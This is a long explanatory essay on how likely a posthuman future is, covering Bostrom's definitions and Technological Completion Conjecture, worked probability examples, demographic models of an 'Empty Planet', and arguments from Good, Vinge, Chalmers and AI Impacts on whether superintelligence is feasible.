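# How likely is a posthuman future if technology keeps advancing and superintelligence is feasible?

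## What is a posthuman future, and what does it depend on?

A posthuman future is one in which civilization originating on Earth reaches a state radically unlike the human condition so far, such as lives that last for centuries, minds well beyond today's best, or a population in the trillions. Mathematicians, philosophers and science fiction writers have discussed the prospect since the 1950s. Many of them think it probable if technology keeps developing and it is possible to build an intelligence far superior to any human's. How probable it is depends partly on evidence about technology and partly on the definition of "posthuman". Writers use the word in different senses, and an estimate that is reasonable for one sense can be far off for another.

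### Meanings of "posthuman"

The philosopher Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorts the long-run possibilities into four families. Humanity may die out. Civilization may collapse and recover over and over. Technology may level off for good somewhere below the posthuman level, which Bostrom calls a plateau. Or civilization may reach a posthuman condition, meaning a condition with at least one of these characteristics:

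- a population of more than one trillion persons
- a life expectancy of more than 500 years
- cognitive capacities, in a large fraction of people, more than two standard deviations above today's human maximum
- near-complete control by most people, most of the time, over what their senses take in
- psychological suffering so reduced that it is rare
- any other change as large or as profound as one of these

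Bostrom admits that the list is vague and arbitrary. Some of its thresholds are closer than they look. The world had about 6.6 billion people when he wrote, so a trillion would be roughly 150 times as many, but the population had already grown more than a thousandfold in the previous ten thousand years. Bostrom also notes that people who kept the death rate of a twenty-year-old throughout life would live about a thousand years on average. Controlling ageing would therefore be enough to pass the 500-year threshold. The last item is the loosest, and it makes the definition easier to satisfy in ways that nobody can list in advance.

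This definition requires a change in the level of technological or economic development and in the conditions of life that go with it, but it doesn't require altered bodies or brains. A trillion people with ordinary bodies and minds, spread across the solar system, would qualify, even if they were all miserable. The definition doesn't imply that the change is an improvement, which is why Bostrom prefers "technological development" to "progress."

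Other sources apply the word to individual beings. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity (for health, thought or emotion) that greatly exceeds what current humans could attain without new technology. *The Transhumanist FAQ*, a reference text of the movement that favours such enhancement, reserves the term for beings whose basic capacities are so far beyond ours that they are no longer unambiguously human. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* describes people free of disease, ageing and inevitable death, with far greater freedom over the form of their bodies. A world can be in a posthuman condition without containing any posthumans, as in the example of the trillion ordinary settlers. One woman who stayed vigorous for three centuries would be a posthuman, but her existence alone would not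 put the world in a posthuman condition.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) uses the term in yet another sense. His "Post-Human era" begins when technology creates intelligence greater than human intelligence. The trillion settlers and people with 500-year lives would not be living in it unless something smarter than them also existed. But the era may contain no humans at all, since Vinge lists the physical extinction of the human race among its possibilities.

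That last case is hard to place in Bostrom's four families. Bostrom counts a species as extinct only if it dies out with no meaningful successor, not if it disappears by turning into something else. Suppose machines displaced humanity and then built a civilization of their own, with trillions of minds. Whether this is extinction or posthumanity depends on whether the machines are a continuation of what came before and whether they are persons. If the question is what becomes of civilization originating on Earth, it is natural to count such a future as posthuman, so a posthuman future could be highly likely even if the outlook for human beings is poor.

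### Superintelligence and the singularity

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that is much smarter than even the most gifted people in nearly all fields, from creative scientific work to wisdom and dealing with others. It could run on a digital computer or a network of computers, or consist of cultured brain tissue, and it may or may not be conscious. Companies and the scientific community accomplish things that no individual could, but they do not qualify because they are not intellects and are worse than a single brain at some tasks, such as holding a conversation in real time.

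Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, offers a scale for how much smarter "much smarter" is. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as capable as an average human being, "AI+" exceeds the most intelligent human, and "AI++", which Chalmers equates with superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. That last level is a higher bar than Bostrom's wording suggests. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone to keep consciousness out of the argument, reasoning that a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

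The statistician Good (1965) described the best-known route from human-level machines to superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble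 powers" and traces Good's mechanism to a 1959 paper.

Vinge built on Good and considered more ways that superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large computer networks and their users might do so together. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain directly. In each case, the greater intelligence would speed up the creation of even greater intelligence. Vinge called the event "the Singularity", a point past which existing models of the world fail. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had already reported a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "singularity" in history, though von Neumann seems to have meant accelerating technology in general.

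Chalmers finds that some writers use "singularity" for any technological acceleration with unpredictable results, and others for a literal divergence to infinity. For the infinite version, suppose computing speed doubles every two years of research, and the researchers are themselves programs that run on the computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physics rules that out, as Chalmers notes, but the process could still run a long way before it reached a physical limit. Chalmers himself prefers a sense between these two, an intelligence explosion of Good's kind, with or without the gain in speed. Bostrom's sense is the most useful for asking about a posthuman future. He uses "singularity" to mean an abrupt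 passage into the posthuman condition, and an intelligence explosion is the usual explanation of how that would happen.

The transition to a posthuman future could be gradual. Bostrom draws two curves that both end in the posthuman zone, one nearly vertical and the other a long, slow climb. At a growth rate of half a percent a year, a population of 6.6 billion would reach a trillion in about a thousand years. This isn't a forecast (the projections Bostrom cites put the population at just over nine billion in 2050), but it illustrates how gradual the change could be within any single lifetime. Bostrom adds that "sudden" and "soon" are separate claims (a singularity could happen overnight eight hundred years from now), though people who believe one usually believe the other.

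So an argument against a singularity is not by itself an argument against a posthuman future. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person rests on implausible assumptions about growth. If Thorstad is right, the case for a rapid transition to a posthuman future loses most of its support, but the case for a gradual one could survive.

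### The two conditions

The continuation condition is the assumption that technological development does not effectively stop. A war that set research back a generation would not violate it if development then resumed. Extinction, a collapse with no recovery, or a ban on research that held everywhere and permanently would violate it.

Bostrom conjectures that if scientific and technological efforts do not effectively cease, civilization will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He calls this the Technological Completion Conjecture. It could be false, because some technology might be physically possible but too hard to develop with any amount of effort, or because people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even while other research continued. Even if the conjecture is true, it covers only what civilization could do,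 and people might choose not to use some capabilities, such as the ability to live for a thousand years.

The feasibility condition means that superintelligence is assumed to be physically possible and that people, or their machines, could build it. Bostrom's definition doesn't specify what a superintelligence is made of, so one workable route is enough to meet the condition, and evidence against one route is not evidence against the others.

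Even if technology keeps advancing and superintelligence is feasible, it might never be built. Chalmers qualifies each step of his argument that superintelligence is coming with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention can all be defeaters. Chalmers does not count everything that would stop a singularity as a defeater, because his prediction would then amount to little more than "it will happen unless it doesn't". Some defeaters would also end technological development as a whole, as a sufficiently destructive nuclear war might. But a lasting worldwide ban on advanced AI alone would prevent superintelligence even if medicine, energy and spaceflight kept advancing.

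### "If" and "only if"

The probability that these conditions hold is a lower bound on the probability of a posthuman future if the conditions are sufficient, and an upper bound if they are necessary.

An "only if" claim makes a condition necessary. A posthuman future cannot happen without the condition, so it cannot be more probable than the condition. For example, someone who thinks continuation is necessary and gives it a probability of 0.8 cannot consistently put a posthuman future above 0.8. An "if" claim makes a condition sufficient, meaning that a posthuman future follows whenever the condition holds, so a posthuman future must be at least as probable as the condition.

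Whether a posthuman future requires superintelligence to be feasible depends on the definition. Vinge's definition requires it, because superhuman intelligence is what makes the era post-human. Bostrom's does not, since a civilization could reach 500-year lives through medicine without ever building a mind better than its own. Continued technological progress comes closer to being necessary under Bostrom's definition, because the world meets none of its thresholds now and it is hard to see how today's technology could get it to one.

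The bolder claim is that continued technological progress and the feasibility of superintelligence are sufficient for a posthuman future. Vinge treats feasibility as sufficient when he says that if the Singularity can happen, it will. A more cautious claim is that the two conditions together make a posthuman future likely, which is a statement about conditional probability.

### From conditions to a number

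The probabilities here are credences, or degrees of belief. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A|B), is the credence one should have in A, assuming B is true. When P(B) is above zero, P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B), so P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A|B).

Write C for continuation, F for feasibility and H for a posthuman future, and take some invented figures. Let P(C) be 0.8. Let the probability of feasibility given continuation be 0.9, and the probability of a posthuman future given both be 0.7. Then

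P(C and F and H) = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504.

Among a thousand imagined, equally likely futures, development continues in 800, superintelligence is also feasible in 720 of those, and 504 of the 720 become posthuman.

The figure of 0.504 is the probability that both conditions hold and a posthuman future comes about. It equals the probability of a posthuman future only if there is no other way to get there. At least one condition fails in the remaining 280 futures, and if a tenth of those become posthuman anyway, they add another 28. The general rule is the law of total probability: divide the possibilities into cases that do not overlap and leave nothing out, multiply the probability of each case by the probability of the outcome in that case, and add up the results. Here,

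P(H) = (0.72 × 0.7) + (0.28 × 0.1) = 0.504 + 0.028 = 0.532.

The 0.1 is an average over two different situations. Development stops in 200 of the 280 futures, and in the other 80 it continues but superintelligence is out of reach. A chance of 0.02 if development stops and 0.3 if it continues would give the same 28 futures. Most of the extra probability (24 of the 28 futures) would then come from worlds where people keep improving medicine, or filling the solar system, without superintelligence.

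So the same beliefs give a posthuman future a probability of 0.7 if both conditions hold and 0.532 overall. Two people who cite these different figures may agree with each other.

### Why the deadline matters

These figures mean little without a date or an explicit "ever". Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built "within the twentieth century". None was, but forecasts that are only "more probable than not" will be wrong fairly often, and this miss doesn't settle whether such a machine will ever be built. Vinge gave specific dates in response to a complaint that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for thirty years. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Chalmers allows much more time. He expects human-level AI "before long", meaning within centuries, and each later step "soon after",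 meaning within decades.

A simple model shows how much the probability of a posthuman future can depend on the time allowed. Suppose that each year, until one of the two happens, there is a 1 percent chance of reaching the posthuman condition and a 0.25 percent chance of extinction. The probability of reaching the posthuman condition is then about 18 percent within twenty years, 57 percent within a century and 80 percent with no time limit. The remaining 20 percent is the chance that extinction comes first. Two forecasters who agree on the yearly chances could therefore publish 18 percent and 80 percent because one forecasts for twenty years and the other sets no time limit.

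A distant or open-ended date can be easier to forecast than a near one. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose location is unpredictable an hour into a journey, but who will predictably have arrived after five hours. Over long periods, though, forecasts need to distinguish between reaching the posthuman condition and still being in it. Extinction is permanent, but a posthuman civilization might return to the human condition. Unless such a relapse is impossible, the chance of having reached the posthuman condition by the year 3000 is therefore higher than the chance of being in it that year.

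The deadline also changes what the two conditions require. A fifty-year halt in research is only a delay if the question has no time limit, but it could decide the answer if the question is about 2100. With that deadline, a superintelligence that nobody could build before 2300 is effectively infeasible.

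## Why would continued technological progress lead to a posthuman future?

Bostrom's case for a posthuman future starts from technology in general rather than artificial intelligence. *The Future of Humanity* defines technology broadly, as all the useful information that people pass on to one another, so it includes language and double-entry bookkeeping as well as tractors. This stock of information has tended to grow from one generation to the next. Bostrom sets no deadline, but argues that if the stock keeps growing, civilization will eventually have the means to change the human condition radically, and that over a long enough period it would be surprising if the human condition lasted.

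### The Technological Completion Conjecture

The argument rests on the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that continued research will eventually yield every important basic capability that technology could provide. Bostrom compares the possible capabilities to a large but finite box, and research to sand that people pour into it. Where they pour determines which parts fill first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills up. For example, if governments stopped funding research on ageing, treatments would take longer to arrive. But microscopes, computers and chemistry would keep improving for other purposes, and might eventually make the problem easy enough for a few enthusiasts to solve.

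The conjecture could be false because people neglect some technology for good, or because some technology is too hard to develop. The sand analogy addresses only the first possibility, since pouring in more sand won't fill a part of the box that is sealed.

To work out which technologies are possible, Bostrom relies on what the engineer Eric Drexler called "theoretical applied science", the study of physical systems that nobody can build yet. For example, an engineer can calculate how strong a material would be before anyone knows how to make it. The method does not always give a definite answer, but Bostrom thinks it is probably the best one available.

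Most of Bostrom's thresholds for a posthuman condition depend on people using a capability, not just having it. Life expectancy is an average over a population, and the cognitive threshold applies to a large fraction of people. The argument therefore also requires that people or their successors widely use at least one of these capabilities. This requirement is modest, since one is enough and demand for longer healthy lives is already strong.

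In *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, Vinding defends a claim related to Bostrom's conjecture. Throughout history, people have improved their technology without any collective plan, because they wanted faster transport, cheaper energy and better computers. Vinding infers that ordinary demand could push technology to its physical limits even if nobody wanted that outcome. But Vinding only calls such a future "plausible", meaning a probability of perhaps more than 10 percent, whereas Bostrom conjectures that the capabilities *will* be obtained.

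### Extinction and recurrent collapse

If civilization never reaches a posthuman condition, it must either die out, keep collapsing and recovering, or level off.

Extinction is the simplest of these. About 99.9 percent of all species that ever lived are extinct. Humanity has survived volcanoes and asteroid impacts for tens of thousands of years, so Bostrom expects the main danger to come from new technology, such as engineered viruses or superintelligent machines. The philosopher John Leslie estimated a 30 percent chance that humanity will not survive the next five centuries, based partly on the disputed "doomsday argument," an inference from humanity's place in time. Bostrom warns that such estimates may be too pessimistic as a group, because scholars who think the threat is severe are more likely to write books about it.

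Recurrent collapse is harder to explain. Every collapse in history has been local, and other societies carried on. A worldwide collapse is conceivable, but Bostrom finds it hard to think of one that people would survive yet could never rebuild from. The cycle could continue forever only if a finely calibrated mechanism brought down every advanced civilization, including those that saw it coming, without ever wiping out humanity. One would expect some round of the cycle to end eventually in extinction, a stable civilization or a posthuman condition.

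### Why a permanent plateau is hard to explain

A plateau could start now or after much more progress, but Bostrom thinks it very unlikely that one has just started. The historian of technology Vaclav Smil describes the past six generations as the period of fastest and deepest change in 5,000 years of recorded history, and it would be odd if the human condition had reached its final form in the middle of it. Bostrom calculated in 2007 that if growth continued as it had over the previous half century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost fifty times richer by 2100. The trend may not hold for that long, but a slowdown would not be enough to show that progress had stopped permanently, as a plateau requires.

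A plateau that begins later avoids the coincidence, but something would still have to stop technology below the posthuman level and hold it there.

Physical limits seem too distant to stop technological progress before it leads to a posthuman future. Vinding's *The future of growth* cites a calculation by the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman that no civilization could keep doubling its processing power at the pace of Moore's law for more than 600 years, even if it colonized space at the speed of light, so growth in computing must level off. But another calculation Vinding quotes puts the limit for a one-kilogram computer some forty orders of magnitude above the performance of an ordinary machine. A civilization that stopped anywhere near such limits would have passed Bostrom's thresholds long before.

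Sheer difficulty is a better candidate for a permanent barrier. If the difficulty consists of many hard but feasible steps, Bostrom thinks it only delays the outcome. People who doubt that ageing will ever be controlled may be thinking of the next 50 or 200 years rather than the next 10,000. Difficulty would block progress for good only if the task couldn't be split into smaller steps. The task might require an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and works only when complete, so engineers couldn't test the parts separately or proceed by trial and error. Charles Perrow, who studied industrial accidents, argued that safety mechanisms can make complex systems more dangerous because they add new ways for things to go wrong. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that software had already run into something like a complexity barrier.

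Even if these arguments hold for some technologies, a plateau requires every route to a posthuman condition to be blocked, including biotechnology, nanotechnology, uploading (the transfer of a mind to a computer) and AI. If each of these four has an independent 50 percent chance of being blocked, the chance that all four are blocked is 1 in 16, or about 6 percent. But the chances may not be independent. A society might become too complex to organize advanced research of any kind, which would block all four routes at once. Bostrom replies that it is unclear whether posthuman technologies would need a much more complex society than today's. A plateau of this kind remains possible, but anyone who predicts one needs to explain why the technologies would require that complexity.

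The reply about feasible steps is also incomplete, because it assumes that civilization has the resources to complete them all. If each step takes twice as much research as the one before, every step is feasible with enough researchers, but the total soon exceeds what a civilization of fixed size could manage in a reasonable time.

The remaining possibility is that people choose to stop short of a posthuman future. Bostrom doubts that such a refusal could be both worldwide and permanent, and adds that the surveillance or mind control needed to enforce it might change human life enough to make it posthuman.

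### Routes that do not need superintelligence

A plateau is hard to explain partly because superintelligence is only one of several ways to avoid it. Medicine that controlled ageing would be enough, even without greater intelligence. Drugs or other treatments might make psychological suffering rare, and virtual reality might give most people near-complete control over what they see and hear.

Uploading is the route Bostrom describes in most detail. Technicians would preserve a brain, slice it and scan the slices with powerful microscopes. Software would reconstruct the network of neurons from the images and combine it with models of how each type of neuron behaves. A large computer would then run the network. With better scans and a faster computer, people would need to understand less about how the brain works. If this worked, it would produce a copy of the original mind, with its memories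 and personality.

Such a copy could meet several of the thresholds. It would not age and could keep backups. It could live in virtual reality. And it could be copied as easily as any other large file: starting from one upload, forty rounds of doubling give more than a trillion, so the limit would be the supply of computers. (Whether a trillion uploads are a trillion *persons* is a further question, which might depend on whether they are conscious.)

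Uploading does not logically require superintelligence, because an uploaded person would be no more intelligent than the original. In practice the two are hard to separate. Uploads might run thousands of times faster than a brain, and a large population of fast copies of the best researchers could work on making better minds. There can't be many plausible worlds in which uploading works but superintelligence is out of reach. Medicine is a better example of a route to a posthuman future that doesn't depend on superintelligence, since a treatment for ageing could exist even if machines never matched human thought.

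Continued technological progress would make a posthuman future more likely even if superintelligence had no chance of being built. The effect would be weaker, because the remaining routes are fewer and probably slower.

### The long run in numbers

Bostrom also argues from the length of the future. If civilization has some chance in every century of leaving the human condition, whether by becoming posthuman or by dying out, these chances accumulate. If the chance is a constant 1 percent per century, the probability that civilization is still in the human condition after *n* centuries is 0.99ⁿ. This is 37 percent after 100 centuries, about 5 percent after 300, and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000, the period over which Bostrom considers extinction.

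This result holds only if the hazard does not fall too fast. Suppose instead that it is 1 percent in the first century and halves every century after that. The hazards then add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 percent, and the chance of ever leaving the human condition is just under 2 percent, no matter how long civilization lasts. Bostrom allows for this when he argues that a pattern such as recurrent collapse will end with probability one unless the chance of a breakout falls to zero fast enough.

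Hazards shrink "fast enough" if their sum over all future centuries is finite. As long as no single century makes an exit certain, civilization then has some chance of staying forever; if the sum is infinite, it has none. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent in the first century, a half of 1 percent in the second, a third of 1 percent in the third, and so on. The hazard keeps shrinking, but the sum grows without limit, so civilization is certain to leave eventually. Yet it would take more than 10²⁹ centuries for the chance of having left to reach one half, and the universe is only about 1.4 × 10⁸ centuries old. An exit can therefore have probability one and still not happen while there are stars.

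There are ways in which the hazard could fall. Bostrom suggests that a very stable political system, with great powers of surveillance, might preserve its status quo for a very long time, and therefore gives a plateau more staying power than recurrent collapse. Uncertainty about the hazard matters too. Imagine someone who thinks it equally likely that the hazard is 1 percent per century and that it is zero because some barrier makes the human condition permanent. For this person the probability of still being in the human condition after 300 centuries is

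(0.5 × 0.05) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.525,

and it never drops below a half. The passage of time wears down the chance of a plateau only in those worlds where a plateau can end. Whether it can end is a question for the arguments about physics, difficulty and refusal, and a longer horizon doesn't answer it.

Nor does leaving the human condition mean becoming posthuman. If the hazards of posthumanity and extinction are both constant, the chance that posthumanity comes first depends only on their ratio. At 2 percent and 0.5 percent per century, it is

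2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8.

The earlier example with yearly chances of 1 percent and 0.25 percent has the same ratio and therefore the same ceiling. As Bostrom says, the cumulative probability of posthumanity increases over time, but it can keep rising forever without getting near one, because some of the probability goes to extinction, which is permanent.

The 80 percent figure assumes that the ratio between the two hazards stays constant. Bostrom mentions the view that the next few centuries are a critical phase, after which superintelligent planning or settlements in space might make civilization much safer. Leslie's 30 percent risk of extinction over five centuries is about 7 percent per century. If the risk stayed at that level for five centuries and then fell to 0.5 percent per century, while the chance of reaching posthumanity remained 2 percent per century, the chance that posthumanity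 comes first would drop from 80 to about 58 percent, with most of the extinction risk falling in the first five centuries.

### How much the conjecture assumes

The strength of the conjecture depends on what "possible" means. Bostrom applies the word to any technology that is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. This makes the conjecture a bold claim that effort will eventually deliver every important capability that physics permits. If "possible" meant that people could actually build the technology, the conjecture would be safer, but its defenders would need separate evidence that people could build a superintelligence or stop ageing before they could apply it to either. Under the feasibility condition, people could build a superintelligence, and the conjecture adds that somebody will if development continues.

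"Important basic capabilities" is also vague. The EA Forum wiki entry *Technological completion conjecture* omits the phrase and describes civilization obtaining "all technological capabilities allowed by the laws of physics". This stronger version is almost certainly false. Physics presumably allows a machine that carves the *Iliad* into one particular moon of Neptune, but nobody may ever bother to build it. Bostrom's wording avoids this counterexample, but without a test of what is important and basic, a defender could dismiss any awkward case as unimportant. Long life and high intelligence are surely important but less clearly basic, since a life expectancy of 500 years might take hundreds of separate treatments.

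The phrase "effectively cease" has the same problem. If research dwindled to a few hobbyists, people would disagree about whether it had effectively ceased. If research were said to have ceased whenever a technology wasn't developed, the conjecture would be true by definition, but Bostrom explicitly says that it is not a tautology. Anyone testing the conjecture would have to decide in advance how little research counts as having effectively ceased.

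The conjecture concerns what civilization has at the end, and Bostrom accepts that the consequences may depend on which technologies come first. But the order of inventions can also decide whether development continues at all. Imagine a weapon that has a 20 percent chance of destroying civilization if it arrives before the defence against it, and a 2 percent chance if it arrives afterwards. A civilization that survives will obtain both technologies in either order, but it is more likely to survive if the defence comes first. This is consistent with the conjecture, which applies only if development continues. Whether it does continue, however, depends partly on which research people choose to do first.

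### A shrinking population

War and prohibition are the obvious ways for development to stop, but it could also run down because there are fewer and fewer people to do it. The economist Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, studied this possibility with models in which growth comes from new ideas and ideas come from people. In the simplest model, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the population, and the population shrinks at a constant rate η. The growth rate of knowledge then shrinks at the rate η as well, and income per person approaches a ceiling:

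y* = y₀ × exp(g / η),

where y₀ is income per person today and g is its current growth rate. If income per person is growing by 1 percent a year and the population is falling by 1 percent a year, the ceiling is e¹, or about 2.7 times today's income. In a second model, ideas also become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. With estimates of that effect from case studies, the ceiling is only 60 to 90 percent above today's income. For comparison, Bostrom cites figures on which world income per person rose by about 860 percent in the twentieth century alone.

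Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, and the mathematics resembles that of the halving hazard. People keep having ideas every year, but the total number of ideas is finite. If the population falls by 1 percent a year, all the years people will ever live from now on add up to what today's population would live in a century. In Bostrom's analogy, people keep pouring sand, but there may not be enough left to fill the box. This makes a posthuman future less likely, whether or not we say that development has "effectively ceased". If we say it has, the conjecture survives, but the continuation condition has failed without any disaster or ban. If we say it hasn't, the conjecture may be false.

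The apparent plateau in the Empty Planet cannot be permanent, because the shrinking population eventually dies out. A population of nine billion that fell by 1 percent a year would drop below a million in about 900 years and be down to one person after about 2,300. For a plateau to last, the population would have to stop falling. But Jones points out that in models of this kind a constant population keeps producing ideas, so living standards rise without limit, though ever more slowly. Jones's model therefore weakens Bostrom's expectation of growth more than it weakens his argument that a plateau is unlikely.

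The demographic premise has become more plausible since Jones wrote. "Terra Incognita" (2026), by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, estimates that world fertility may fall below replacement level this year, which "has never happened before in our history as a species" (quoted in Pethokoukis, 2026). They expect the population to peak at nine billion in 2056, according to *新研究* ("New study"), an article in the Chinese outlet 红星新闻 (Red Star News, 2026). The United Nations forecast in 2024 that it would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also find that fertility is trending downward in 219 countries and territories and has clearly stabilized over the long term in none. Both forecasts count against the slow route to a posthuman condition, in which ordinary population growth eventually produces a trillion people.

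The population decline may not last for centuries, and Jones says that the model is not a forecast. Some groups have many more children than others. Jones mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, which has averaged more than seven children per woman in recent decades. If one person in a thousand belonged to a group that grew by 1 percent a year while everyone else declined by 1 percent, the group would be half the population in about 345 years. This assumes that the children stay in the group and keep its habits for about twelve generations, which is a strong assumption. But the Empty Planet outcome requires that no group anywhere ever manages this.

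Economists have also asked whether better use of people could make up for having fewer of them. Kortum (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, a discussion of Jones's paper, observes that the world uses little of the ingenuity it already has, and that using more of it would delay the problem. In Jones's models, a permanent doubling of research productivity would raise the ceiling on income but not remove it. In the first model, the ceiling would rise from 2.7 to 7.4 times today's income. In the second, it would rise only from between 1.6 and 1.9 times to between 1.9 and 2.5 times.

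Boikos, Bucci and Sequeira (2022), in *May Human Capital Rescue the Empty Planet?*, remove the ceiling by replacing Jones's population size with total human capital, which is the number of people multiplied by their average skill. If skill per person rises faster than the population falls, knowledge and income can both grow forever. If it rises more slowly, technology stagnates, but income per person continues to grow because each person is still becoming more skilled. When they add the benefit of smaller school classes and fit the model to data, technology levels off in the very long run. This result is still good for living standards, but it counts against the Technological Completion Conjecture, which is about technology.

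Other replies differ on how much education can achieve. Bucci, Carbonari and colleagues (2024), in *Human Capital-based Growth with Depopulation and Class-size Effects*, review a model by Feichtinger and colleagues in which investment in education can eliminate the Empty Planet outcome. They also cite an empirical study by Siskova and colleagues, which found that a 10 percent fall in fertility goes with a rise of only about 1.2 percent in human capital per person, and less in countries whose populations are already falling. These data favour the view that education can't make up for a shrinking population. And if skill kept growing at even 1 percent a year, it would multiply about 21,000-fold in a thousand years. Schooling could hardly improve an ordinary brain that much, and people that capable would presumably have passed Bostrom's cognitive threshold already.

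Two of the escapes Jones mentions have the same character. If medicine brought mortality close to zero, the population could grow despite low fertility, but life expectancy would then far exceed 500 years. Alternatively, AI could produce the ideas. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, concludes that growth models of the same family predict explosive growth if AI can substitute for human labour, since the number of researchers would no longer depend on births. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects the large gains to come only once automation has reached the great majority of the tasks that still hold research back.

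A falling population therefore limits the time available for progress, which the argument had left open-ended. In Jones's second model, knowledge gets halfway from its present level to its ceiling in 85 to 133 years. If the decline continued, a civilization hoping for medicine or machines to rescue it would have to make much of the necessary progress in the next century or two, while it still had enough researchers.

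## Is superintelligence technically feasible?

The Technological Completion Conjecture supports a prediction of superintelligence only if superintelligence is something that technology can provide. This can mean at least four things:

- Superintelligence is physically possible: the laws of nature allow such a system to exist.
- It is buildable in principle: some series of deliberate steps would produce one.
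- It is buildable by us: people, or machines that people make, could find those steps and carry them out.
- It is affordable: somebody could pay what it costs.

Each claim implies the ones above it, so a consistent person can't consider a claim more likely than any claim above it. The feasibility condition is the claim that we could build superintelligence. Without a deadline, requiring that we can also afford it adds little, because a civilization that keeps growing richer can eventually pay for things that would bankrupt it today. With a deadline of 2100, the cost could determine whether we can build it in time.

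Something can be physically possible even if nobody can build it. *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of a waterfall whose water moves exactly as the water at Niagara Falls moved over the last ten minutes. This is physically possible, because it has just happened, but people may never be able to make it happen again on purpose. Nobody could work out where all the water had been, and even with a fairly detailed description, small errors would soon grow until the copy flowed differently from the original.

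AI Impacts thinks that these difficulties don't apply to superhuman intelligence. It doesn't explain why in detail, but a good reason is that the builder of a superintelligence doesn't have to reproduce a particular mind, and any of a vast range of designs would do. Similarly, anyone can make a waterfall by damming a stream, but recreating Niagara is hard because only one outcome counts as success.

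### The argument from brains

By "superhuman AI", AI Impacts means a set of systems that together match human performance at virtually every task and substantially surpass it at some. Its argument that such systems are feasible has seven steps:

1. Human brains prove that human-level intelligence is physically possible.
2. There is no known reason to think that brains are near the limit of possible intelligence.
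3. Artificial minds would have some built-in advantages over brains.
4. So superhuman AI is very likely to be physically possible.
5. Its physical possibility strongly suggests that people could create it.
6. Existing AI systems already do many of the things that human minds do, which suggests that modified versions of the same methods could match human minds.
7. So superhuman AI is very likely to be feasible.

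The argument from brains has to rely on humanity as a whole to show that human-level performance is possible, because no single brain can do every task as well as the best human at that task. Supporting all of humanity is expensive, so AI Impacts counts only the labour of the person who does each task. The cost of an operation, for example, is the surgeon's time, not the upkeep of eight billion people. This is reasonable, but it leaves open what one machine that could do every job would cost. If a brain can hold only one career's worth of knowledge, a machine that could take up any career would need far more storage than a brain and might cost more.

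People already do some tasks about as well as they can be done. They can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and a superintelligence couldn't do much better than a person at choosing lunch from a menu. Go and most other tasks leave more room for improvement on human performance, though AI Impacts admits that it has not seen a careful accounting. The advantages of machines are easier to measure. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. Signals in the brain travel at hundreds of metres a second, and light in an optical cable travels about a million times faster. A supercomputer can also fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit in a skull and run on food.

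Most of these are advantages of speed and size. Chalmers distinguishes speed from intelligence, so a person's mind running a million times faster would not be more intelligent in his sense, although it could do a century's thinking in under an hour. Even if all seven steps are sound, a system that matched people at nearly everything and beat them at some things would still not be a superintelligence.

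### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers argues for the whole distance. On his scale, which runs from AI (human level) through AI+ to AI++ (superintelligence), the argument is as follows, with "absent defeaters" understood in every line:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

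The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise. The steps up to AI+ depend on what people can build. The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on whether smarter designers produce proportionately smarter designs.

Chalmers assumes that people will build what they are able to build unless a defeater stops them, so he spends most of his argument arguing that they are able to build a superintelligence. He concedes that the line between inability and a defeater is blurred, giving limited resources as an example. If a superintelligence cost more than the world could spend, one person might say that people can build it but can't afford to, and another that they can't build it.

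One argument for human-level AI relies on emulating the brain. The brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws. People will be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior. An emulation that behaves roughly like a person counts as human-level AI, so there will be human-level AI unless something prevents it. Bostrom's account of uploading involves the same technology, but this argument doesn't need the copy to be conscious or to be the same person as the original.

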